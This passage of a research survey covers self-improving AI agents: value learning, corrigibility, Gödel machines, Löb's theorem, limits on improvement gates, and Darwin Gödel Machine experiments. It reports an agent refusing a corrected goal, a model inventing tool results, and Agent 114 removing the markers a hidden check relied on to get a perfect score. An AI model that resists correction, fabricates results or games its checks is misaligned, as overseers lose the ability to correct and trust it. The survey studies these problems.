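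Dewey also argues that the agent cannot deliberately make a convenient utility function more probable, as long as its beliefs obey the laws of probability. If the drone thinks you are equally likely to be at home or at work, asking you will lead it to each answer half the time. If it persuades you to say "home" wherever you are, your answer is not evidence and the odds stay even. But a careless designer might write a rule that treats the word "home" as conclusive however the drone obtained it. The drone could then choose its own goal by persuading you to say "home".

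One test for this flaw, suggested in the forum post, is whether the agent would expect to gain from a magic button that rewrites human brains. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, explains that the danger is greater with values than with facts because an agent that is learning values already has some, and these can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it manipulates the process. Armstrong reports a full solution to the problem for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but notes that this type of agent may be too restrictive.

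### De Blanc's problem: when the concepts disappear

Dewey's agent can change its mind about what is valuable, but it still has to be able to interpret every utility function in its pool. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things that its new model of the world (its ontology) does not contain. In one of his examples, an agent that learned classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, it can't tell which states satisfy its goal.

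The designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and its inputs are only a proxy for that. He proposes translating the utility function instead. If φ maps states of the new model to states of the old one, and U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). If the map is uncertain, the agent averages U over the old states that s might correspond to.

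To find φ, de Blanc's program also looks for a map in the other direction, and adjusts both maps until each model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the prediction back, the answer should be nearly the same as the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings, and the program doesn't use the names of the states to match them.

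De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. After ten runs, the best map matched the ends to the old ends, the second position to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore kept its goal, with a utility of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere.

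The same map would have worked less well for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position, the map would have assigned a utility of 1 there and 0.503 in the middle. The original goal gave no reason to value the middle half as much, because the old corridor had no middle position.

The translation depends on the original utility function, the agent's possible actions and sensor readings, and the rule for comparing the two models, all of which stay fixed in this method. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. His search also found several local optima, so a different run could produce a different translation.

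Hibbard's model-based agent faces a similar problem from the start, because its designers must describe things it has not yet learned about. For example, they might define utility as 1 when John Smith is healthy, and rely on the agent to find something in its model that matches "John Smith" and "healthy". If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps exploring. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that will match.

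### Preserving the designers' mistakes

An agent that preserves its goals perfectly will also preserve any mistakes in them. Suppose the chess agent's designers accidentally gave it 1,000 points for a draw as well as for a win. The agent learns to play for draws and averages 900 points per game. The designers offer it a corrected utility function, under which it would win 60 per cent of its games and draw 10 per cent. Under its current function, those results are worth only 700 points per game. Refusing is therefore worth 9,000 points and accepting 7,000, so the realistic agent refuses.

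Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. *The Veto Variable* goes further, arguing that such an agent treats the people who set and enforce its goal as another part of the environment to shape. If they keep the agent from achieving its goal, it has an incentive to interfere with them.

One reply is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, as Dewey does. The agent can then treat the designers' correction as evidence that draws were never valuable. This moves the risk to the pool of utility functions and the rule for weighing evidence, which the agent will try just as hard to preserve. If the designers left the right function out of the pool, the agent cannot learn it from any amount of evidence.

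*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead looks for goals that lead an agent to accept updates through a designated channel. A corrigible goal gives the agent no reason to resist updates. The paper calls such a goal interruptible if the chance of an update interrupting an action never changes which actions are best, and recursively corrigible if any new agents it gives the agent a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Without the recursive condition, an agent that accepts every update could still build a successor that rejects them all.

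The agent should not seek out changes to its goal either. *Corrigibility Transformation* tests for this by capping the value of a changed goal at the value of keeping the present one. Suppose the blackmailed agent expects 6,000 if it keeps its utility function and 7,000 if it adopts the blackmail-proof one, both measured by its present function. The cap reduces the 7,000 to 6,000. If the cap changes which actions are best, the original goal gave the agent an incentive to tamper with that goal.

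In his 2015 book, Hibbard aims to preserve the intention behind the design while the agent's knowledge and human values continue to develop. He proposes that the agent learn human values statistically and judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time, to stop it from raising its score by changing what people want. He also recognises how hard it is to prove that such a system will behave ethically, and suggests estimating and minimising the probability of failure.

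Accepting a correction is of little use if the agent can no longer learn from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws on a finding by Wang and others that changes that improve an agent's performance can damage its ability to learn and generalise later. For example, if an agent freely expands the range of hypotheses it can fit, a limited number of corrections may no longer generalise to new cases. The chess agent might accept that yesterday's draw was worthless and still play for a draw today.

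## The Gödel machine and the limits of automatic approval

An ideal agent keeps its utility function because it can predict what would happen if it replaced the function. A real program needs a way to make such predictions, and the strictest is mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

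### Proof before every change

The machine begins with two programs. One interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function u. Usually u is the expected total reward from the present until the end of the machine's lifetime.

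The proof searcher writes a candidate rewrite and tries to prove a "target theorem" about it:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here s(t₁) is the machine's internal state at time t₁, Env(t₁) is the state of the environment, and ⊕ means "with this bit changed to". The rewrite starts when the switchbit equals 1. In words, expected reward is higher if the machine runs the rewrite at t₁ than if it keeps its present code. When the searcher finds a proof, it checks that there is still time before t₁, sets the bit to 1 and hands control to the new code.

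If the machine keeps its present code, it also keeps searching for rewrites. Suppose its expected reward is 100 units with no rewrite and 110 with a rewrite it has just found. If further searching would lead to a rewrite worth 130, and adopting the first would rule that out, then the target theorem is false and the machine will not prove it from sound axioms. Schmidhuber therefore calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal. The theorem also covers later rewrites, because the value of the new code includes the effects of every change it will make.

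The machine may change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old function. It therefore cannot switch to a bogus function that assigns huge rewards. The essay-writing agent's first change to its marking scheme would have failed this test.

The hardware reserves the clock and the variable that holds the machine's inputs, so no rewrite can change them. A rewrite can change anything in the software, including the axioms and the proof searcher. The old utility function therefore constrains the machine only while it judges its own replacement, which is all that Koch's argument requires. The design has no step for undoing a rewrite, so reversing one would take a new proof, and the machine may have deleted its proof searcher by then. Schmidhuber mentions this deletion as a possibility in environments where the best plan is to repeat one simple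 action forever.

### Why practical systems gave up on proof

A proof that a rewrite is good can be trusted only if the axioms are true. The rules of chess are easy to write down as axioms, but an agent that answers customers' letters would need axioms about customers. If these wrongly stated that customers never leave, the machine could prove that ignoring complaints does no harm. If the axioms contradicted each other, it could prove any target theorem, so Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that they are consistent. He allows axioms that give only probabilities or a range of possible environments, which helps, but somebody still has to choose the range.

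Finding the proofs also takes a lot of computation. The initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-finding programs and gives longer programs a smaller share. In a language with only two instructions, a program 100 instructions long gets about 1 part in 10³⁰ of the time. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof with the slow one.

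According to Schmidhuber, how hard the proofs are depends on the task and the axioms, and people usually do not know in advance whether a provably good change exists. It may sometimes be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment the change takes, without calculating the exact utility of making the change or not making it. He acknowledged that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, but replied that people cannot do much about such improvements either. Engineers, however, adopt changes without proof by trying them out and keeping the ones that work.

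In 2006, Schmidhuber still considered it an open practical question which theorems designers should supply as axioms so that the machine need not derive everything from scratch. Most of the field had moved from logic to statistical learning, and Hibbard points out that AI's recent successes followed that change. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that practical self-improving systems have replaced proof with empirical tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, for instance, tests its new versions on a benchmark and stores them in an archive. AI systems have become far better at proving theorems since 2003, but they still need true axioms about the world to prove anything useful about an agent acting in it.

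### The Löbian obstacle

Even with perfect axioms and unlimited time, an agent that relies on proof has trouble trusting another agent that does the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. By analogy with a repeating pattern of tiles, they called agents "tiling" if each approves building a similar successor with the same goal.

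Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse and takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action will keep the plants from freezing. It considers building a successor that plans faster but follows the same rule and uses the same T. The first agent does not know which actions the successor will take, but it knows that the successor will have a proof that each one is safe. To approve the successor, it needs to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe". T cannot justify this inference in general, although people make it without hesitation.

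The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. In other words, T can prove that its proof of a statement would be trustworthy only if it can already prove the statement itself. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability:

1. Construct L so that T proves it equivalent to "□L → φ".
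2. If T proves L, it also proves □L → φ. So T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. Whenever T proves something, it can prove that it has done so, which gives □L → □□L. Together with step 2, this gives □L → □φ.
4. Adding the assumption □φ → φ gives □L → φ.
5. But that is L. So T has proved L, and can therefore prove □L.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give φ.

If φ is the statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent. A consistent T cannot prove this, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

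The greenhouse agent can therefore approve its successor only by proving in advance that every action the successor might take is safe, and an agent that could do this would have little need for a successor. The Gödel machine can face the same problem when a rewrite produces new code that will itself act on proofs. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that any rewrite with a proof is a good one, but it does not guarantee that the machine can find proofs for the rewrites its designers most want.

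### Weaker successors, and successors that put things off

An agent can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉. After ten generations, however, the latest agent uses plain T and can't approve any further successor that relies on proof. Each generation also reasons with a weaker system than its predecessor used, which is the opposite of what self-improvement should achieve. The method is adequate if the designers know how many rewrites the agent will need.

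Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described constructions in which the chain need not run out. One uses an endless series of theories, each able to trust the next. Another, from Benja Fallenstein, leaves the number of remaining levels, κ, unspecified. An agent trusts its successor's proofs with κ − 1 in place of κ. The successor also leaves κ unspecified, so it can use the same system as its maker. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought these constructions only partly solved the underlying puzzle. Hibbard notes that their agents are not utility maximisers, since each looks for an action that provably achieves a goal rather than for the best action.

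In 2014 Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that too much trust causes a different failure. Suppose an agent must make sure that a button eventually gets pressed, and it can either press the button now or leave it to a successor. If it trusts all its successors' proofs, it can conclude that a later version will press the button, and so it waits. Each successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares discussed partial solutions, but a fully satisfactory agent has to avoid both this "procrastination paradox" and the Löbian obstacle. A fixed deadline removes the paradox, because the last version before the deadline cannot leave the task to a successor.

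*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to decide whether to rely on a particular judgment about a particular action, which is much easier than affirming that all the second agent's judgments will be correct. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The part it cannot rewrite then serves as an anchor, like the protected code that Lenat added to EURISKO after a rule had credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

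The obstacle also affects many standard models of knowledge and belief. Löb's argument assumes a reasoner that believes everything it can prove, draws the consequences of its beliefs, and believes that it has the beliefs it has. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several logics widely used in game theory, computer science and philosophy make these assumptions. These logics become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences like L, because they also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs don't contradict each other. The paper proposes two new logics that avoid the problem and still model human-like knowledge and belief plausibly.

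### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem applies to agents that demand proof, but Armstrong observed that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation. In the paper's definition, one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other agent, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later selves to keep them.

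Some ways of making decisions fail this test for reasons unrelated to logic. Suppose a being that predicts you perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse. If such an agent learned of the game before the toss, it would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

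Updateless decision theory removes this incentive by having the agent choose the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if the environment responds only to what the agent does, not to how it thinks. In that case, any self-modifying policy has the same results as an ordinary policy that behaves the same way.

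They do not find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later decisions to trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle" requires that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. Another version of the theory comes closer to meeting this requirement, because the agent chooses one response at a time while uncertain about its other responses.

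An agent that chooses one response at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it believes the probability that it presses red on the other occasion is above two thirds, red looks like the better choice, and it may press red both times and receive only $5. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues can prove that the one-response-at-a-time agent tiles if they assume that such problems never arise, but they concede that the proof depends too heavily on this assumption. They then look for weaker assumptions in a simplified setting where each self-modification changes only one response.

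*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned research note, extends their result to agents that do not know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. It argues that the apparent advantage of self-modifying cannot exceed the agent's errors in estimating values and choices, and that under certain conditions the average error falls to zero as the agent learns. The agent could still make an occasional large error even when the average is small, and a single bad rewrite might be enough to change it permanently.

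All these results concern successors that decide in much the same way as their makers. *Embedded Agency* describes a harder problem, in which the successor is also more intelligent and the maker may not fully understand its own goals.

### A program that is good only if the gate rejects it

In most self-improving systems, the agent does not have to trust its successor, because a separate gate, such as a test suite or a reviewing model, accepts or rejects each change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any such gate could be reliable. It would have to accept only real improvements (soundness), accept all of them (completeness), and always finish with an answer.

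They prove that no program can do this. Let an agent's true score be 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain test input, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. The present agent, p, outputs 0. A candidate replacement, q, contains a copy of the gate. When q receives the test input, it runs the gate to decide whether to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate approves the replacement and 1 if the gate rejects it.

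| Gate's verdict on q | Output of q | Is q better than p? | The gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | No | It accepts a change that is no improvement |
| Reject | 1 | Yes | It rejects a real improvement |

The gate is wrong whether it approves or rejects q. To submit itself to the gate, q needs a description of its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others. A computer-checked version of the proof accompanies the paper.

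Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs do. Their proof adds a specific program that defeats the gate. This program models the practical danger that a system that proposes changes may learn to predict the gate and produce changes that exploit it.

Several obvious modifications do not help. If the gate uses coin flips and is wrong at most a third of the time, another program could try every possible sequence of flips and take the majority verdict, which would recreate the impossible gate. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to build, but q still exists, and an agent that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict them. Asking only for one improvement from a list of proposals also fails, because the only potentially useful program on the list could be one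 that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise.

### Why proof misses infinitely many improvements

A gate is sound if it never accepts a bad change and complete if it never blocks a good one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate can simply reject or accept every change. The Gödel machine's gate is sound if its axioms are true, and it is far more useful than one that rejects everything, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind fails to accept infinitely many improvements.

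A program could list every change that such a gate would ever accept by generating all possible proofs in turn and noting what each one establishes. But no program can list all the real improvements, because some of them replace an agent that runs forever without answering, and no amount of waiting shows that an agent will never answer. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many improvements, since if it missed only a finite number, adding them to the program's list would make it complete.

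With the simple score used here, a proof system that can verify any completed run will miss an improvement only when the agent being replaced never answers. The theorem is therefore little help in estimating how many everyday improvements a proof-based gate would reject.

### What a time limit restores

In practice, tests have time limits. Suppose an agent now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate has to check only a fixed number of proposals. The gate can run each proposal for T steps and accept one that scores higher than the present agent. This procedure always finishes, accepts only changes that raise the timed score, and finds such a change whenever the proposals include one.

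The program q can no longer do the opposite of the gate's verdict, because it would have to run the gate inside itself. The gate runs each candidate for up to T steps, so it takes more than T steps in total, and q would exceed the time limit and score 0. The limits may vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance. With further restrictions, such as a finite set of actions and a cap on computation at each step, the result also covers agents that interact with an environment.

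All these guarantees concern the timed score, which is a proxy for the true one.

### Eight tasks and four accepted changes

Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which the timed score rises at every step while the true score falls. In the eight-task case, the first version solves every task, but too slowly for the time limit. Each later version solves one more task within the limit and fails one more altogether.

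| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A gate that measures the timed score perfectly accepts all four changes, but it does not measure what a slow version would have achieved with more time. This limitation exists even though no version tries to deceive the gate and the scoring rule never changes.

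Comparing each version with the original exposed the gradual decline in the essay example, but here it does not show the loss if it uses the same time limit. Under that limit, version 4 beats version 0 by four tasks to none. The loss appears only if somebody reruns the tests with a limit long enough for the slow answers to arrive.

Moser and colleagues therefore recommend using a short limit for routine decisions and periodically re-testing with a longer one. The re-test has to include earlier versions, because version 4 scores 4 under either limit and a long test of it alone would reveal no discrepancy. The system also has to keep earlier versions so that they can be restored. It is not yet known how quickly such drift can grow if the agent adapts to the re-test schedule, for example by making its losses appear too slowly for even the longer test to detect.

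The theorems also do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always finishes with an answer. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on judgment from outside the loop. People would not necessarily make better decisions, since a reviewer who waits only a minute for each answer would approve the same four changes. But a person can notice that a time limit is keeping them from seeing something and extend it, which a gate with a fixed limit cannot do.

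### Changes that make an agent unable to learn

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when an agent's improvements damage its later ability to learn, a conflict they call the utility-learning tension. They use a standard measure of a learner's capacity, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples for which the learner can fit every possible combination of yes and no answers.

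In one of their examples, the learner separates points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can fit any labels on two points, but it cannot fit yes, no, yes on three, because it changes sign only once. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 points, even ones chosen by coin toss. If the learner may raise the degree by one whenever this improves its utility on the examples it has, each change can look beneficial. But the degree is soon high enough to fit any labels on those examples, and a perfect fit is then no evidence that the learner will classify the next point correctly.

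Wang and colleagues prove that a learner keeps its general guarantee of learning from a limited number of examples only if there is a fixed upper limit on the capacity of all the versions it could become, taken together. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because an agent that can switch to any fixed predictor can fit anything, even if each version contains only one predictor and so has no flexibility of its own.

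Their remedy is to accept a new version only if it passes two tests. The first requires the measured error on separate validation data to fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely measurement error and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The threshold includes 2ε because the old version may be better than measured and the new one worse, each by up to ε. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by at least 5 points. The second test requires the new version to stay within a family of predictors whose capacity has a fixed limit that depends on the amount of training data.

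With high probability, every change that passes both tests then reduces the true error by at least τ. This also limits how many changes the gate can accept. For example, if τ is 1 percentage point, the true error starts at 30 per cent and the best predictor in the family has an error of 10 per cent, the gate can accept at most 20 changes. The designers can reuse the same validation data throughout if they fixed the family and the thresholds before looking at it.

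Unlike the timed gate, this gate guarantees an improvement in the true error, because the validation data are a random sample of the task that matters and the test counts the same kind of error. It would not detect a difference between that task and what the designers really want. The theorem also assumes that the data keep coming from the same source, which fails if the agent's actions change the data it receives.

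The limit on capacity may be stricter than many systems need. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well despite having far more capacity than such guarantees allow. Losing the guarantee therefore does not mean the agent will fail to learn. Their proof that an agent will increase its capacity without end assumes a utility function that rewards capacity for its own sake. It is also hard to calculate a reliable upper limit on capacity for an agent that writes its own tools and code.

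*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* applies the result to safety measures. Human feedback training, written principles and the findings of testers who try to provoke bad behaviour all depend on the agent remaining able to learn from correction.

The two-test gate works only while the agent cannot weaken it. An agent that gains utility from extra capacity has a reason to raise its capacity limit, and if it can edit the gate, something else must protect the gate. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unmodifiable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to the gate to preserve the capacity limit. They do not claim to have solved the regress that arises when each safeguard needs another.

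## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: agents that rewrite their code against a fixed benchmark

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change to its code instead of proving beforehand that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program, with every version scored on a fixed benchmark. The main benchmark, SWE-bench, consists of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. For each report, the agent has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the agent has not seen.

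The agent rewrites only its scaffold, including the tools it uses to read and edit code, while its language model stays the same. Because it makes these rewrites with those tools, a version that is better at coding should also be better at improving itself.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The archive starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round begins with a random draw of a parent from the archive. An agent that solves a share α of its test tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

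w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent and has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the program picks it slightly more often. No weight falls to zero, so the program may still pick a poor version.

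Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent then carries out this request on its own code, which produces a child.

The diagnosing model's input also includes the benchmark's private tests, so answers could leak into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no memorised answers.

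Testing is expensive, so the program does it in stages. The child first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40 per cent of the first 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive attempts another 140.

The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. About half of the children in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. Most of the selection happens later, when the system chooses parents, because low-scoring agents are unlikely to be chosen. The system has no step for undoing a change and hardly needs one, because the parent stays in the archive and can have other children.

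### From 20 to 50 per cent

In 2025, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents had acquired tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage. They had also begun to make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best one.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one of its parts. Polyglot, their other benchmark, consists of programming exercises in several languages.

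| Version of the system | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on 50 Polyglot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most. The agent could then build only on its latest working version, so one bad rewrite made every later improvement harder. In the full run, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both.

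The 50 per cent is the best of many noisy scores on tasks that also guided the search, so some of it may be luck. Polyglot is a fairer test because it played no part in that run. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9 per cent of it, against 14.2 per cent for the first agent, so much of the improvement was general. But improvements did not always carry over to other models. The best agent from a separate run on Polyglot scored 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark with the model used in that run, more than twice the first agent's score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8 per cent, about one percentage point above the first agent's 35.6.

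### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to correct a fault in the language model. When the record of earlier steps became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had not run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code write markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated a tool call would tend to copy these markers, so a checking function searched for them in the model's own text. The researchers hid this function from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

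Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It earned up to one point on a task if the function found no invented tool use, and up to one more if the model also used tools in every call. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

The run lasted 150 rounds. Agent 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had not solved the problem. Its code now recorded tool calls in a different format, without the markers the checking function looked for, so the function would find nothing even if the model was still inventing results.

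Agent 96 came second with 1.67, without gaming the check. Its ancestors first improved the logging, so that the agent could detect more reliably whether a tool had run, and then tried several remedies. One was to delete invented tool calls from the model's text. This stops the model from building on a false result, but it is only a partial solution because a test that the model falsely reported running still has not been run.

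Agent 114 had the highest score, so anyone choosing by score alone would have picked it. The archive had kept the code change that produced the score, so the researchers could see how the agent got it.

The checking function was hidden, but it relied on markers produced by code that every agent could edit, and only an instruction protected those markers. EURISKO's rule H59 had used a similar gap to write its own name into the records on which the ratings were based. The scoring rewarded Agent 114's change regardless of the reason for it, and the agent may not have been trying to cheat. A comment in its new code describes the change as a move to a structured format, which is a common way to tidy a program.

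Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score less often when they could not see the checking functions, though the paper gives no figures. An agent that can read a check can target its weak points directly instead of finding them by chance or inferring them from its scores. It would have been safer for a program outside the agent to record the tool calls, because then no edit to the agent could have removed the evidence.

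### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to select high-scoring agents as parents, but an agent that codes well may be bad at producing better versions of itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured how well different ratings of an agent predicted the best score any of its descendants reached. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rating correlated with that best score at 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

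Their own system rates an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

rating of a = tests passed in a's clade / (tests passed + tests failed in a's clade)

Suppose agent A passes 6 tests out of 10 and its two children pass 3 each. Together, the three agents in this clade pass 12 of 30, for a rating of 0.40. Agent B passes 4 out of 10, but its two children pass 6 and 8, so its clade's rating is 18/30, or 0.60. The Darwin machine would favour A as a parent, while the Huxley machine would favour B. The clade rating correlated with later success at 0.78 and 0.63, even after Wang and colleagues left out the test results most directly tied to the outcome they were predicting.

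A rating based on few tests is unreliable, so the program adds randomness to its choice. It draws a random number for each agent and picks the agent with the highest draw. Each number comes from a range that centres near the agent's rating and narrows as its clade accumulates tests, so an agent from a little-tested clade can still be picked when its rating is not the highest. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

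The program also tests one agent on one task at a time, so it can stop testing a hopeless version early. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least as large as the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.

Both machines started from an agent that solved 40 per cent of the 60 tasks, and each could run 800 tests. The Huxley machine reached 56.7 per cent and the Darwin machine 53.3, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computation is more convincing, since the Huxley machine used 517 hours of processor time and the Darwin machine used 1,231.

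Wang and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of each clade's potential would be enough to reproduce the original Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. A clade's pass rate is only an estimate of that potential, based on tests already taken, much as the success-story algorithm uses rewards already collected.

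In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tested this way of choosing parents with a stricter separation of tasks. They used one set of tasks to guide the search and pick the final agent, and reported scores on another set that the search never used. Over twelve runs with GPT-4o, the average score rose from 81.2 to 85.1 per cent on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming problems, and from 22.0 to 25.7 per cent on Polyglot. Taking the best of 96 early edits gave 82.8 and 24.2 per cent, so part of the gain did not require many generations of edits.

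### Hyperagents: editing the procedure that writes the edits

Both machines rely on the assumption that an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible for coding, but getting better at writing poetry does not make an agent better at rewriting its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also depends on a diagnosis prompt that its designers wrote for coding tasks and that no agent can change.

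*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) puts the procedure that writes the modifications in the same editable program as the code that does the task, and calls the combined program a hyperagent. Its initial instruction for self-modification is just to modify any part of its own code. The hyperagent can consult the archive and earlier results on the training tasks, and it decides what to change.

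| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does the task | Editable | Editable |
| Code that carries out a modification | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that decides what to modify | Fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main runs |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |

A hyperagent can rewrite its learning rule but not its success criterion. Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change how they were scored, to prevent gaming and keep the runs comparable.

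The main experiment in Hyperagents used two tasks in the same run. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forwards, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

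Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 rounds. The table gives median scores on test tasks that the agents never saw during the search, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Modification procedure fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
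| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
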